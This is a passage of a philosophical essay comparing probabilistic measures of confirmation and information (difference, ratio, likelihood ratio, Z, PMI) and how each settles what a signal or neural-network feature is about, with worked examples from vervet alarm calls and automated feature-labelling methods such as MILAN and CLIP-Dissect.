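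A perfect test is positive for everyone with the disease and for nobody else. The likelihood ratio is infinite for any test that gives some true positives and no false positives, even if it misses nine patients in ten. The likelihood difference reaches its maximum of 1 only for a perfect test. Roche acknowledges in a footnote that the likelihood difference would presumably also count as a measure of discrimination, and that we might then have to reconsider the usual objections to it.

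### Z and deductive logic

The case for Z starts from the idea that support extends logical entailment. Crupi and colleagues propose two principles. One, closely related to logicality, is that proof should always score higher than anything short of proof, and refutation lower than anything short of refutation. Of the measures they consider, only the likelihood ratio and Z satisfy it.

The other is that support should be symmetric wherever logic is. If being an ace rules out being a face card, then being a face card rules out being an ace, so refutation is symmetric. Entailment is not, because being a jack entails being a face card but not the other way round. A measure should therefore be symmetric between evidence and hypothesis when the evidence is unfavourable, but not when it is favourable. Crupi and colleagues work through seven ways of swapping or negating evidence and hypothesis, and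 prove that Z is the only one of their nine measures whose symmetries match those of logic in every case.

One argument that uncertain evidence should behave like proof uses an example of three machines that examine playing cards with 95% accuracy. One reports whether a card is a jack, another whether it is a face card, and the third whether it is an ace. A report of a jack seems to support a report of a face card more than the reverse. Reports of an ace and a face card seem to count against each other equally, although neither rules out the other.

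They also tested the measures against people's judgements. Each of 26 participants saw ten balls drawn from an urn and judged, after every draw, how much it supported each of two hypotheses about which urn it was. Z predicted these judgements best, with average correlations of 0.76 for one hypothesis and 0.78 for the other. The correlations were 0.74 and 0.75 for the likelihood ratio, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, and 0.57 and 0.59 for the difference measure. This is some evidence that Z captures what people mean by support. But the two hypotheses were rivals and equally probable at the start, so the experiment did not test how people choose between "dog" and "animal".

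Fitelson agreed that proof should count as the strongest support, but he used this to argue for the likelihood ratio. He noted that no other proposed measure both met this condition and gave a hypothesis a higher score whenever the evidence left it more probable. Crupi and colleagues reply that Z meets both conditions, so the likelihood ratio was unique only until someone proposed Z. Since both measures meet these conditions, the conditions cannot favour Z over the likelihood ratio either. The case for Z therefore rests on the principle about symmetry.

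Neither principle helps much in determining what a signal is about. If a signal proves that there is a dog, it also proves that there is an animal, a living thing and something other than a building. These weaker claims are equally good conclusions in logic, since an argument stays valid when we weaken its conclusion. They are steadily worse descriptions of what the signal is about, but they all receive the highest score.

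Dretske would break the tie by choosing the most specific content that the signal guarantees, but this works only for error-free signals. Our feature guarantees none of the three contents, so there is no tie to break, and Z ranks "animal" first. As the candidates become broader and more trivial, their scores approach 1.

### Sprenger's argument from causal strength

What a signal is about often causes the signal. For example, an eagle causes monkeys to call, and a dog in a picture causes a feature to fire. Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, looks for the right measure of how strongly a cause affects its effect. The probabilities are those we would find by intervening, for instance by adding a dog to a picture, because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

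Sprenger assumes that causal strength increases with the probability of the effect given the cause, and decreases with its probability given some alternative to the cause. He adds a rule for broadening the effect. If extra homework makes both a pass with honours and a regular pass more probable, it should be a stronger cause of passing overall than of either kind of pass. If it makes honours more probable but a regular pass less probable, it should be a weaker cause of passing overall than of honours. Sprenger proves that any measure that obeys this rule must subtract the effect's probability given the alternative from its probability given the cause.

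Sprenger chooses the likelihood difference, p(E|H) − p(E|not-H), which subtracts the probability of the effect when the cause is absent. Subtracting the overall probability of the effect, p(E), would make a drug's score in a medical trial depend on how many patients the researchers assign to each group, and the drug's strength should not depend on this choice. With 100 patients on the drug and 50 on a placebo, p(E|H) − p(E) could be at most 1/3, and with the numbers reversed it could be as high as 2/3.

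He reaches the same measure from a requirement about causal chains. If a cause affects its effect only through one intermediate step, the strength of the whole chain should be the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose an eagle raises the probability that a monkey is startled from 0.05 to 0.95, and being startled raises the probability of a call from 0.1 to 0.9. The links have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, and their product, 0.72, equals the amount by which the eagle raises the probability of a call, from 0.14 to 0.86.

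When we ask what a signal is about, we hold the signal (the effect) fixed and vary the content (the cause). Sprenger's requirement about broadening instead holds the cause fixed and varies the effect. If we apply the same idea to the content, by broadening "dog" to "dog or other animal", we get one of the conditions that lead to the ordinary difference measure, p(H|E) − p(H). In the image example, the likelihood difference ranks "dalmatian" first, while the ordinary difference ranks "dog" first.

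Sprenger also rejects Good's premise about irrelevant additions. Rain in New York increases umbrella sales there but has no effect on whether FC Barcelona wins its next match. Sprenger therefore thinks the rain must have a weaker effect on "high umbrella sales and a Barcelona win" than on umbrella sales alone. A measure based on the ratio of p(E|H) to p(E|not-H) gives both the same score, which he treats as a reason to reject it, whereas Good required this result. Both can be right, because adding an irrelevant fact may weaken a causal connection without weakening evidence. We can rank contents without choosing between the two views, because adding an irrelevant event to the signal multiplies every content's likelihood difference by the same number and so leaves the order unchanged.

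### A requirement for content, and the problem of error

None of these arguments begins with a requirement about content. A natural requirement would be that if the signal occurs exactly when some content holds, that content should score higher than every other. For example, if a feature fires on all dogs and nothing else, "dog" should score higher than "dalmatian", "animal" and "not a building".

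As we saw, the difference measure meets this requirement, while the ratio and the likelihood ratio allow ties. Z fails for the same reason as the likelihood ratio, so the requirement excludes three of the main measures. The difference measure isn't the only one left, though, because the likelihood difference and normalised PMI also reach their maximum only for an exact match.

It also leaves open how to rank contents that match imperfectly. Our original feature fires on 100 of 1,000 images. Suppose one candidate covers 90 of those 100 images and no others, and another covers all 100 plus 80 on which the feature does not fire. The difference measure gives the narrower candidate a score of 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81 and the broader one 1 − 0.18 = 0.82. Many people would call the narrower candidate the better match, since the feature fires on every image that candidate covers but on only 56% of those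 the broader one covers.

A more basic objection is that a signal whose content is exactly its firing conditions can never be wrong. Suppose 12 of our images show wolves and the feature fires on all of them. "Dog or wolf" scores 0.81 on the difference measure and "dog" scores 0.70, so on this measure the feature is a dog-or-wolf detector that classifies the wolves correctly, not a dog detector that mistakes them for dogs. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because whenever a signal seems to make a mistake, we can add the cause of the mistake to its content with an "or".

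On the difference measure, "dog or wolf" scores higher than "dog" whenever the feature fires on wolves at more than its overall rate of 10%. If the feature had fired on only two of the twelve wolves, and on correspondingly more of the remaining animals, "dog or wolf" would still have scored slightly higher, at 0.708. On the ratio measure, "dog" would have scored higher, by 8 to 7.3.

The monkeys' alarm calls show how much this matters. An eagle was near in 90 of the 1,089 minutes with a call, and harmless birds caused the calls in the other 999. Suppose harmless birds are near in 9,990 of the 100,000 minutes, and never at the same time as an eagle.

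| Content | Base rate | Posterior | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eagle | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.08 | 83 | 90 |
| Harmless bird | 0.0999 | 0.917 | 0.82 | 9.2 | 100 |
| Eagle or harmless bird | 0.1009 | 1 | 0.90 | 9.9 | Infinite |

Anyone studying these monkeys would say that the call is about eagles and that most calls are false alarms. Of the three measures, only the ratio ranks "eagle" first. The other two rank "eagle or harmless bird" first, which would mean that the monkeys never give a false alarm. The ratio allows for error because it ignores how often the signal occurs when the content is absent. For the same reason, it can allow too much error, as when it makes our feature a dalmatian detector that is wrong nine times out of ten.

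One response is that natural information was never supposed to be capable of being false. Scarantino follows the philosopher Paul Grice in distinguishing the way smoke means fire from the way the words "there is smoke" mean smoke. Only the words can be false. Scarantino hopes that a theory of natural information will help explain how words and other representations get their meaning, but he doesn't claim that the probabilities are enough to explain it. He also reports Jonathan Birch's objection to Skyrms. Skyrms takes a signal's propositional content to be that the actual state is one of those the signal has not ruled out, and Birch argues that such a content can never be false.

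On this view, we can use the score to identify which states of the world are correlated with the call, but we need another reason to say that the monkeys are wrong about the harmless birds. A biologist might say that the call exists because it helped earlier monkeys escape from eagles. That would make "eagle" the content even if another candidate scored higher on every measure.

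## Ways of doing without a single correct measure

Looking to a call's evolutionary history is one way to settle its content without deciding which measure is correct. Other options are to use different measures for different questions, to report all the probabilities instead of a single score, or to make only the claims that hold under every measure.

### Pluralism

No measure validates every argument, and Brössel thinks the most likely reason is that confirmation theorists have had different concepts in mind. He quotes the philosopher James Joyce, who argues in an unpublished paper that the measures capture "different, but entirely legitimate, concepts of evidence". Carnap had made a similar point about science in general, saying that people have often argued fruitlessly over two definitions because both sides wrongly thought they were defining the same thing.

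Joyce also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem, which traces the differences between the main measures to two choices. We can express the total evidence for a hypothesis as a probability or as odds, and we can compare the evidence before and after by dividing or by subtracting. For our image feature, the four combinations rank these contents first:

| | Divide | Subtract |
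| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Dalmatian (ratio) | Dog (difference) |
| Odds | Animal (likelihood ratio) | Animal (odds difference) |

On one reading that the entry describes, the ratio and the likelihood ratio are compatible because they measure different things. The ratio measures the change in the total evidence for a hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio measures the change in the net evidence, meaning the evidence for the hypothesis compared with the evidence against it.

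The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes’ Theorem* has an example in which these two questions get different answers, both correct. About 13% of students have taken geometry, and about 70% have taken algebra. In a mathematics exam, 94% of the geometry students pass, compared with 71% of the algebra students, so the ratio is higher for geometry (1.88 against 1.42). But 44% of students without geometry pass, and fewer than 1% of students without algebra do, so the likelihood ratio is about 106 for algebra and only 2.2 for geometry. Geometry is the course whose students do best, and algebra is the one students can hardly pass without.

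Brössel says that pluralists still have to show that confirmation theory needs at least two measures, and to give a criterion for excluding measures that capture nothing important. Without such a criterion, a measure such as 1/p(H) − 1/p(H|E), which scores a single picture of a dalmatian in snow ten times as high as "dalmatian", would be as legitimate as the rest. Steel, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, distinguishes two versions of the likelihood principle, finds a compelling Bayesian argument for only one, and concludes in favour of a restricted pluralism.

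Another problem for pluralism about content is how to count errors. If our feature is about dalmatians, 90 of its 100 firings are errors. If it is about dogs, 20 are, and if it is about animals, 2 are. A pluralist can report all three figures, but anyone who wants to know how often the feature is wrong still has to choose one.

Godfrey-Smith would say that we expect too much of the word "content". The word suggests that a signal either has a given meaning or doesn't, when a signal can be connected to the world in several ways, each important for a different purpose. He therefore saw no need to choose between posteriors and changes in probability, and Scarantino agrees. A signal plainly has both of those, but it is harder to accept that firing in response to a poodle is both correct and an error.

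### Reporting every probability

Scarantino's own definition of content lists both the PMI and the posterior of every state, so it doesn't have to choose between them. These two numbers also give the state's base rate, because PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior to the base rate. Here is the calculation for our feature, with the images sorted into four groups that do not overlap.

| State | PMI (bits) | Posterior | Base rate |
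| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatian | 3.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 10 = 0.01 |
| Other dog | 2.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 ÷ 7.78 = 0.09 |
| Other animal | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 ÷ 0.90 = 0.20 |
| No animal | −5.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 ÷ 0.029 = 0.70 |

Adding the first two rows gives the base rate and posterior of "dog", and adding the first three gives those of "animal". The difference, the ratio, the likelihood ratio and Z depend only on a content's base rate and posterior, so readers who prefer a different measure from Scarantino's can work out the scores.

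This doesn't work for a state that the signal rules out, because its posterior is 0 whatever its base rate was. If the signal rules out only one state, we can still find that state's base rate by subtracting the others from 1. If it rules out several, we can find only their total. The missing base rates affect only the difference measure, because any state that a signal rules out scores 0 on the ratio and the likelihood ratio and −1 on Z.

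Scarantino's list also omits how often the signal occurs, which affects normalised PMI. For a feature that fires on 10% of images, "animal" scores slightly higher than "dalmatian" on that measure (0.51 to 0.50). If a feature with the same base rates and posteriors fired on only 1% of images, "dalmatian" would score higher (0.33 to 0.26). Adding the signal's overall probability to the list would fill this gap.

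Skyrms's list contains only the PMIs. If there are just two states, such as "dog" and "no dog", and the signal changes their probabilities, the list is enough to recover the base rates, because the base rates must add up to 1 and so must the posteriors. With three or more states, it generally isn't. For example, two sources with different base rates can both have the list 2, 1 and −2 bits.

| | State A | State B | State C |
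| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMI (bits), both sources | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| First source, change in probability | 0.13 to 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.72 to 0.18 |
| Difference | 0.39 | 0.15 | −0.54 |
| Likelihood ratio | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| Second source, change in probability | 0.025 to 0.10 | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.15 |
| Difference | 0.075 | 0.375 | −0.45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | 5.0 | 0.12 |

The difference and the likelihood ratio both favour state A for the first source and state B for the second. Someone who had only Skyrms's list could not tell the two sources apart. (In Skyrms's own models the base rates are part of the set-up, so the modeller already knows them.)

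A full list of probabilities shows how the signal changes the probability of each state, but it doesn't determine which state the signal means. To pick one, we need a measure or some other reason for the choice. The same problem can arise in a rough summary. Scarantino suggests that we might describe an eagle call by saying that it supports the presence of an eagle "to a high degree", but whether a degree is high depends on the measure. Rises in probability from 0.89 to 0.99 and from 0.01 to 0.11 have the same likelihood ratio, but the first has a PMI of 0.15 bits and the second 3.5 bits.

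The list also depends on how we divide the states. The four groups above don't single out black dogs, for example, so a feature that responded mainly to black dogs could have the same list.

### Asserting only what the measures agree on

A more cautious approach is to say that one content fits a signal better than another only if every reasonable measure agrees. The weak law of likelihood, the principle that Brössel treats as common ground, can serve this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem calls it "a minimal form of Bayesianism to which all parties can agree". For a feature, it favours the content with the higher firing rate and the lower false alarm rate. (In the encyclopedia's version, one of the two rates may be equal.)

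We can show that this condition is enough to make the main measures agree. Among contents that a signal makes more probable, the ratio ranks by firing rate. Z ranks by false alarm rate, with the lowest first, because in these cases it equals 1 − p(E|not-H) / p(E). If one content does better on both rates, it must also have the higher likelihood ratio, which is one rate divided by the other. It must have the higher difference too, because

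difference = p(H) × (ratio − 1) = [1 − p(H)] × Z.

The first formula gives the better content the larger difference when that content has the higher base rate, and the second does when it has the lower base rate. When the base rates are equal, both formulas do.

| Content | Firing rate | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dalmatian | 1.00 | 0.091 |
| Dog | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| Animal | 0.33 | 0.003 |
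| Grass | 0.20 | 0.075 |

"Dog" and "animal" both beat "grass" on both rates, so we can safely say that the feature is about either of them rather than grass. But from "dalmatian" to "dog" to "animal", the firing rate gets worse and the false alarm rate gets better, so the principle does not rank these three. It does not even rank "dalmatian" above "grass", because "dalmatian" has more false alarms.

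We might settle for saying that the feature is "about dogs, at some grain". That is enough for finding features related to dogs and skipping those that respond to grass, but not for counting the feature's errors or predicting whether it will fire on a wolf. It is also vaguer than it sounds, because the principle excludes very few broad descriptions. In our earlier example, "not a building" has a firing rate of 0.20 and no false alarms, so none of the contents in the table beats it.

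When the measures agree about grain, their agreement guards against a peculiarity of any one of them, but it can still mislead because they may share a weakness. In the example where the feature fires on all 12 wolves, "dog or wolf" has a firing rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, both better than the 80% and 2.2% for "dog". "Dog or wolf" therefore scores higher on every measure, and the feature's mistakes about wolves are no longer counted as mistakes.

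### Choosing by purpose

People who use a signal for a particular job often don't need a measure of how much it raises a probability. The *Supplement* describes a drug test that detects 95% of heroin users and clears 90% of non-users, in a population where 3% use heroin. A positive result raises the probability that someone is a user from 3% to about 23%. An employer who would dismiss anyone with a positive result needs the posterior of 23%, because it means that more than three quarters of the people dismissed would not be users. A clinic that wants to find as many users as possible needs the percentage of users the test detects, which is 95%.

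When both kinds of error matter, we can add up the harm they do. Suppose a picture library with 1,000 images must choose which tag to attach when our feature fires. "Dalmatian" would give 90 wrong tags and no missing ones, "dog" 20 wrong and 20 missing, and "animal" 2 wrong and 202 missing.

| Cost of a wrong tag | Cost of a missing tag | Total for "dalmatian" | Total for "dog" | Total for "animal" | Cheapest |
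| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 40 | 204 | Dog |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 220 | 2,022 | Dalmatian |
| 20 | 1 | 1,800 | 420 | 242 | Animal |

"Dalmatian" is the best choice if a missing tag is more than 3.5 times as bad as a wrong one. "Animal" is the best choice if a wrong tag is more than about 10 times as bad as a missing one. Between those limits, "dog" is the best choice.

Even this calculation depends on whether we compare the errors that remain or the errors the feature removes. With both costs at 1, "dog" leaves the fewest errors. But without any tags, the library would be missing 100 dog tags and 300 animal tags. Using the feature to tag dogs cuts the errors from 100 to 40, a reduction of 60, while using it to tag animals cuts them from 300 to 204, a reduction of 96. So "animal" is the better choice if the library wants the largest improvement. If the library already knows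 that its customers search for dogs, that purpose determines the content, and the probabilities only show whether the feature is good enough.

The more serious objection is that purposes change. If the library changed its prices, a different tag might become the cheapest, but it would be odd to say that the feature was now about something else. Purpose is a good guide to which label is useful, but to give a signal content of its own, we need a use that belongs to the signal rather than to whoever is studying it.

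### Use and function in animal signals

On some theories, what an animal signal is about depends on the use that explains why the signal exists. Suppose a vervet monkey loses 1 unit of feeding by taking cover, and the equivalent of 200 units by being in the open when an eagle is near. Taking cover is then worthwhile if the probability of an eagle is above 0.005. In our original example, the probability was 0.001 before a call and 0.083 after one, so the monkey should take cover only when it hears a call. Over 100,000 minutes, taking cover at every call loses 1,089 units and saves 18,000. All of the saving comes from the 90 calls made when an eagle is near, and the 999 calls for harmless birds only add to the loss. The link with eagles therefore explains why the monkeys respond to the call, even though "harmless bird" scores higher on both the difference and the likelihood ratio.

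A large increase in probability doesn't guarantee that a signal is useful, either. Where eagles are near for one minute in ten, a call raises the probability of an eagle by 0.81, compared with 0.08 in the first example. But even without a call the probability is about 0.011, which is high enough that the monkeys should stay under cover all the time, so the call makes no difference to what they should do.

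Godfrey-Smith points out that a signal might greatly raise the probability of one state and hardly affect that of another, even though its link to the second explains why senders and receivers keep using it. He identifies deception in a similar way. Male vervets sometimes give false alarm calls to keep a rival away. These calls depend on honest ones, since receivers would stop responding if false ones became too common. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao develop a notion of functional content, which they regard as richer than informational content alone and especially important for explaining how a signal can be false.

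On such a theory, probability raising can supply a list of candidates, and use or function can determine which of them the signal is about. Stegmann describes an earlier definition of Shea's that would produce a long list. On this definition, a signal carries correlational information about every condition it makes more probable, as long as there is a common natural reason for the connection. All the measures agree on whether a probability has gone up, so the choice of measure doesn't affect this list. But it does matter if we shorten the list by setting a minimum score. Requiring a difference of at least 0.1, for example, would remove "eagle" and keep "harmless bird".

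The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed a cut-off that doesn't need a measure. As Stegmann reports, she required a correlation to be strong enough to have influenced how organisms use the sign, through natural selection or learning. Stegmann points out that information then depends partly on the user's history, so it doesn't exist independently of the organisms that use it.

Experiments on learning suggest that no measure of probability raising could replace this appeal to history. Stegmann describes rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise. When experimenters then added a light to the noise before each shock, the rats did not learn to expect a shock from the light alone, although the light also made a shock more probable. In other experiments, quails that became ill after drinking blue water learned to avoid it, but those that became ill after drinking flavoured water did not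 learn to avoid the flavour. Whether an animal uses a correlation therefore depends on what it already expects and what its species can easily learn, as well as on the probabilities.

### Function and grain

Function can explain why an eagle call is about eagles and not about harmless birds, but it is less helpful when one candidate content is just more specific than the other. Vervets sometimes give their leopard call when they see a cheetah. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch notes that this is a malfunction only if natural selection favoured the call for indicating leopards rather than large predators in general. Birch also doubts that false signals are always malfunctions, because an animal that deceives others to its own advantage may be functioning properly.

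Birch therefore proposes instead that a signal's content is the information it would carry in the nearest separating equilibrium. In a separating equilibrium, each state of the world has its own signal, which senders give when they observe that state and at no other time. Real populations are often not in such an equilibrium, but they can be closer to one than to others.

Birch illustrates this with a model in which an animal, either healthy or needy, can signal to a donor, who then decides whether to help. In some versions, the population settles into a pattern where needy animals always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. In the nearest separating equilibrium, usually only needy animals would signal. The signal therefore means that the sender is needy, and it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

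This account makes the choice of measure irrelevant, because a signal in a separating equilibrium makes one state certain and rules out all the others, so every measure ranks that state first. But the account depends on how we divide up the states. If leopards and cheetahs count as two states, the vervets are not in a separating equilibrium, and a leopard call for a cheetah can be an error. If "large cat" is a single state, the vervets may be in a separating equilibrium, in which case the call is correct. Birch calls this the partition problem and says that it affects every account of content based on information theory.

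Birch has no solution but suggests that we could treat two states as one if every response always has the same payoff in both. For example, the presence of a leopard and the presence of a cheetah would count as one state if every response worked exactly as well against either animal. But payoffs in nature depend on very small differences in circumstances, so this test might divide the world far too finely.

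By the same test, "dog" would be the right grain for our feature if mistaking a dog for a cat mattered to whatever uses the feature, but mistaking one breed for another never did. It is not obvious what that user would be. Skyrms counts interactions between neurons as signalling, but Godfrey-Smith thinks it unclear whether the neurons in brains like ours fit the sender-receiver model. For an artificial network, we could treat the later layers as the receiver, or the people who rely on the network's output. If differences between breeds mattered to one of these receivers but not the other, the same feature could have a different grain for each.

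## How methods for labelling neural features build a measure in

A large network can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label one by one, so researchers usually automate the job. Typically, a program scores many candidate labels for a feature and keeps the highest-scoring one. By choosing how to score the labels, researchers also choose a measure, which influences whether the program labels the feature "dalmatian", "dog" or "animal".

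### Weighted PMI

Two methods from 2022 use a score called weighted PMI:

weighted PMI = log₂ p(H|E) − λ × log₂ p(H)

The researcher sets λ (lambda), usually between 0 and 1. At 0, the score ranks labels by their posteriors alone, and at 1 it is ordinary PMI. In between, a larger λ lets a rarer label win with a lower posterior. For example, a label half as common as another wins at λ = 1 if its posterior is more than 50% of the other's, but at λ = 0.2 its posterior must be more than 87% of the other's.

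For our feature that fires on 100 of 1,000 images, the scores are as follows.

| λ | Dalmatian | Dog | Animal | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3.32 | −0.32 | −0.03 | Animal |
| 0.2 | −1.99 | 0.34 | 0.32 | Dog |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 1.67 | 1.01 | Dog |
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 1.71 | Dalmatian |

Two labels tie when λ equals the log of the ratio of their posteriors divided by the log of the ratio of their base rates. For "animal" and "dog" this is log(0.98/0.80) ÷ log(0.30/0.10), or about 0.18. For "dog" and "dalmatian" it is about 0.90. The label is "animal" when λ is below 0.18, "dog" between 0.18 and 0.90, and "dalmatian" above that. Adding images without animals, on which the feature doesn't fire, doesn't change these thresholds, because it divides all three base rates by the same number. The difference measure switched from "dog" to "animal" when we added 9,000 such images.

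When λ is below 1, weighted PMI is not strictly a probability-raising measure. Our feature's firing raises the probability of grass from 0.20 to 0.40, and so lowers the probability of "no grass" from 0.80 to 0.60. But at λ = 0.2, "no grass" scores higher (−0.67) than "grass" (−0.86). "Grass" scores higher only when λ is above about 0.29. A researcher could avoid this by first discarding every label that the firing makes less probable.

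### MILAN

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes a short description of a neuron in a vision network. For each of about 20,000 neurons, they first collected the 15 images that activated it most strongly and marked the regions where it was active. Three people then described what the regions had in common.

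The researchers used these descriptions to train two models. An image-captioning model estimates the posterior, which here is the probability that a person would give a certain description to this neuron's images. A language model estimates the base rate, the probability that a person would use that description regardless of the neuron. Both probabilities measure how people would describe images, not what share of the images show a dog.

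MILAN defines the best description as the one with the highest PMI, but searching for it directly tended to produce disfluent text. A phrase's PMI is the sum of its words' contributions. A word such as "the" is about as likely in a description of one neuron as of another, so it adds almost nothing, while an unusual word that suits the neuron adds a lot. The researchers therefore reduced the weight of the base rate, setting λ to 0.2. They also scored only the 50 candidates produced by a search of the captioning model, which excluded descriptions with a very low posterior.

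The tests of MILAN used networks left out of the training data and compared its descriptions with ones people had written. The scores below measure how similar the two texts are.

| Network and training images | Highest posterior | MILAN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Hernandez and colleagues say that this result justifies using PMI. But λ was 0.2 in all their experiments, so they compared only 0.2 with 0. A small correction for the base rate helped on all four networks, though only slightly on the last. We can't tell from this whether a λ of 0.6 or 1 would have done better.

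We also can't carry over the limits of 0.18 and 0.90 from the image example. In that example, "animal" must have at least as high a posterior as "dog", because every dog is an animal. In MILAN, the probabilities of different descriptions sum to 1, and most people who see 15 pictures of dogs will write "dogs" rather than "animals". A low λ therefore favours common wording, which isn't necessarily broad but can be vague, because a vague phrase fits many neurons. MILAN does sometimes produce vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns".

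### CLIP-Dissect

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) avoided the need for human descriptions by using CLIP, a model trained on image-text pairs to score how well an image and a text match. Their method scores each image in a collection against each word in a list, records how strongly the neuron responds to each image, and picks the word whose scores across the images best fit the neuron's responses. They tried four measures of this fit, including weighted PMI.

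For weighted PMI, λ was set to 0.6 and only the 28 images that most activated the neuron were used. These settings were chosen because they worked best on the final layer of a network trained on ImageNet, where each neuron stands for one class and its correct label is the name of that class.

The choice of score made a large difference. Averaged over four collections of images, cosine similarity (a standard way of comparing two lists of numbers) gave 10% of final-layer neurons exactly the right label, weighted PMI 61%, a method that compares rankings 68%, and the variant SoftWPMI 77%. SoftWPMI used a λ of 1, which makes it full PMI, but we can't credit the improvement to λ because SoftWPMI also used 100 images instead of 28, put less weight on the weaker activations, and used a different setting for turning CLIP's matches into probabilities.

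Oikarinen and Weng also used SoftWPMI for hidden neurons, because it did best in this test. The test favours specific labels, since 118 of the final-layer neurons stand for breeds of dog and "dog" would be a wrong answer for all of them. Nobody knows in advance how specific a hidden neuron's label should be. In an early layer, for example, CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably just detects stripes. The researchers attributed such errors to a failure to separate a concept from the objects associated with it.

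The base rate may have contributed to this error. CLIP-Dissect estimates a word's base rate by averaging its probability over all the neurons in the layer. If many neurons in an early layer respond to stripes, "stripes" has a high base rate, which lowers its score but not the score of "zebra". A neuron's label can therefore change when only the other neurons in the layer change, much as the probability of an eagle given a call changed when the monkeys moved.

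CLIP-Dissect also uses an unusual posterior, the probability that all the chosen images have the concept, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the separate images. Suppose CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 for three images and 0.001 for a fourth, and gives "pet" 0.3 for all four. "Dog" has the higher average, at 0.45 to 0.30, but the products are about 0.0002 for "dog" and 0.008 for "pet". One image that doesn't fit can therefore greatly lower a label's posterior. SoftWPMI reduces this problem by allowing for the possibility that an image doesn't belong in the set.

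CLIP-Dissect can find labels for concepts that none of its images show. It gave the correct breed to 46 of the 118 dog-breed neurons using a collection of images with no dogs. If we estimated the probabilities by counting, "dalmatian" would have a base rate and a posterior of 0, so their ratio would be undefined. The formula is the same as in confirmation theory, but CLIP's probabilities measure how much an image resembles a dalmatian more than how often dalmatians occur.

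Both papers compared their results with Network Dissection, a 2017 method that does use counts. It takes images in which people have labelled every pixel, and divides the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the area where either is true. In our example, counting whole images instead of pixels gives 10/100 = 0.10 for "dalmatian", 80/120 = 0.67 for "dog" and 98/302 = 0.32 for "animal". "Dog" scores much higher than the others because the measure penalises both misses and false alarms. But the score can't show whether a concept has become more probable, because it has no fixed value when the neuron and the concept are unrelated.

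### A feature for Arabic script

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) proposed a label and tested it by counting, rather than searching for the best label. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and found a feature that responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data (the words and word fragments a language model reads) were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% when its activation was above 5. We can calculate the measures from these figures.

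| | Posterior | Difference | Ratio | PMI (bits) | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barely active | 0.25 | 0.25 | 190 | 7.6 | 260 |
| Active at any level | 0.81 | 0.81 | 620 | 9.3 | 3,300 |
| Activation above 5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 750 | 9.6 | 38,000 |

Arabic script is so rare that the difference between the posterior and the prior is almost the same as the posterior. The ratio of posterior to prior is already high when the feature is barely active, even though three quarters of the tokens at that level are not in Arabic script. It then rises only about fourfold as activation increases, because it cannot exceed 1/0.0013, or about 770. The likelihood ratio rises almost 150-fold over the same range.

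Since the posterior depends so much on activation level, a label based only on the strongest activations may not describe the weaker ones. Oikarinen and Weng noticed that their labels for vision networks fitted the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed things only slightly related to the label.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether Arabic script is usually present when the feature is active (the posterior) and whether the feature is usually active when Arabic script is present (the firing rate). They gave priority to the posterior because they mainly wanted to show that the feature, unlike many neurons, doesn't respond to a mixture of unrelated things. The posterior is a good test for that, but a poor test of how broad the label should be, since any broader label would have a posterior at least as high.

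Suppose text in all non-Latin alphabets made up 2% of tokens, and 90% of the tokens on which the feature was active. "Non-Latin alphabet" would then score higher than "Arabic script" on the difference measure, by 0.88 to 0.81. "Arabic script" would score higher on the ratio, by 620 to 45, and on the likelihood ratio, by 3,300 to 440. It would also score higher on weighted PMI at any λ above about 0.04, so even MILAN's small correction would be enough to select it in this case.

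The ratio measure might yield an even narrower label. When the tokeniser splits an Arabic character into several tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last one. It also doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature fires instead. Since the ratio ranks labels by firing rate, a description that left out these tokens would rank higher.

Bricken and colleagues also built a measure into how they decided what counts as Arabic script. They scored each piece of text by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in Arabic script to its probability in the whole dataset. They call this a likelihood ratio, but because the whole dataset includes Arabic script, it is PMI in the terms used here. They used the same kind of score for a feature that responds to DNA sequences, and counted text as DNA if it scored above 0, which means that the text made DNA even slightly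 more probable. Because DNA is so rare in the dataset, text could double its probability and still almost certainly not be DNA. This probably mattered little in practice, because the scores formed two fairly distinct groups.

### Rare labels and small counts

PMI's bias toward rare contents becomes a bigger problem when a program searches a long list of labels. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 images, including 80 of the 100 that show dogs. "Dog" then has a PMI of 6.32 bits. Suppose the list also has 5,000 labels that each apply to only one image and are unrelated to the feature. Because the feature fires on 1% of images, about 50 of these labels will by chance apply to an image on which it fires. Each will have the highest possible PMI, 6.64 bits, and so score higher than "dog".

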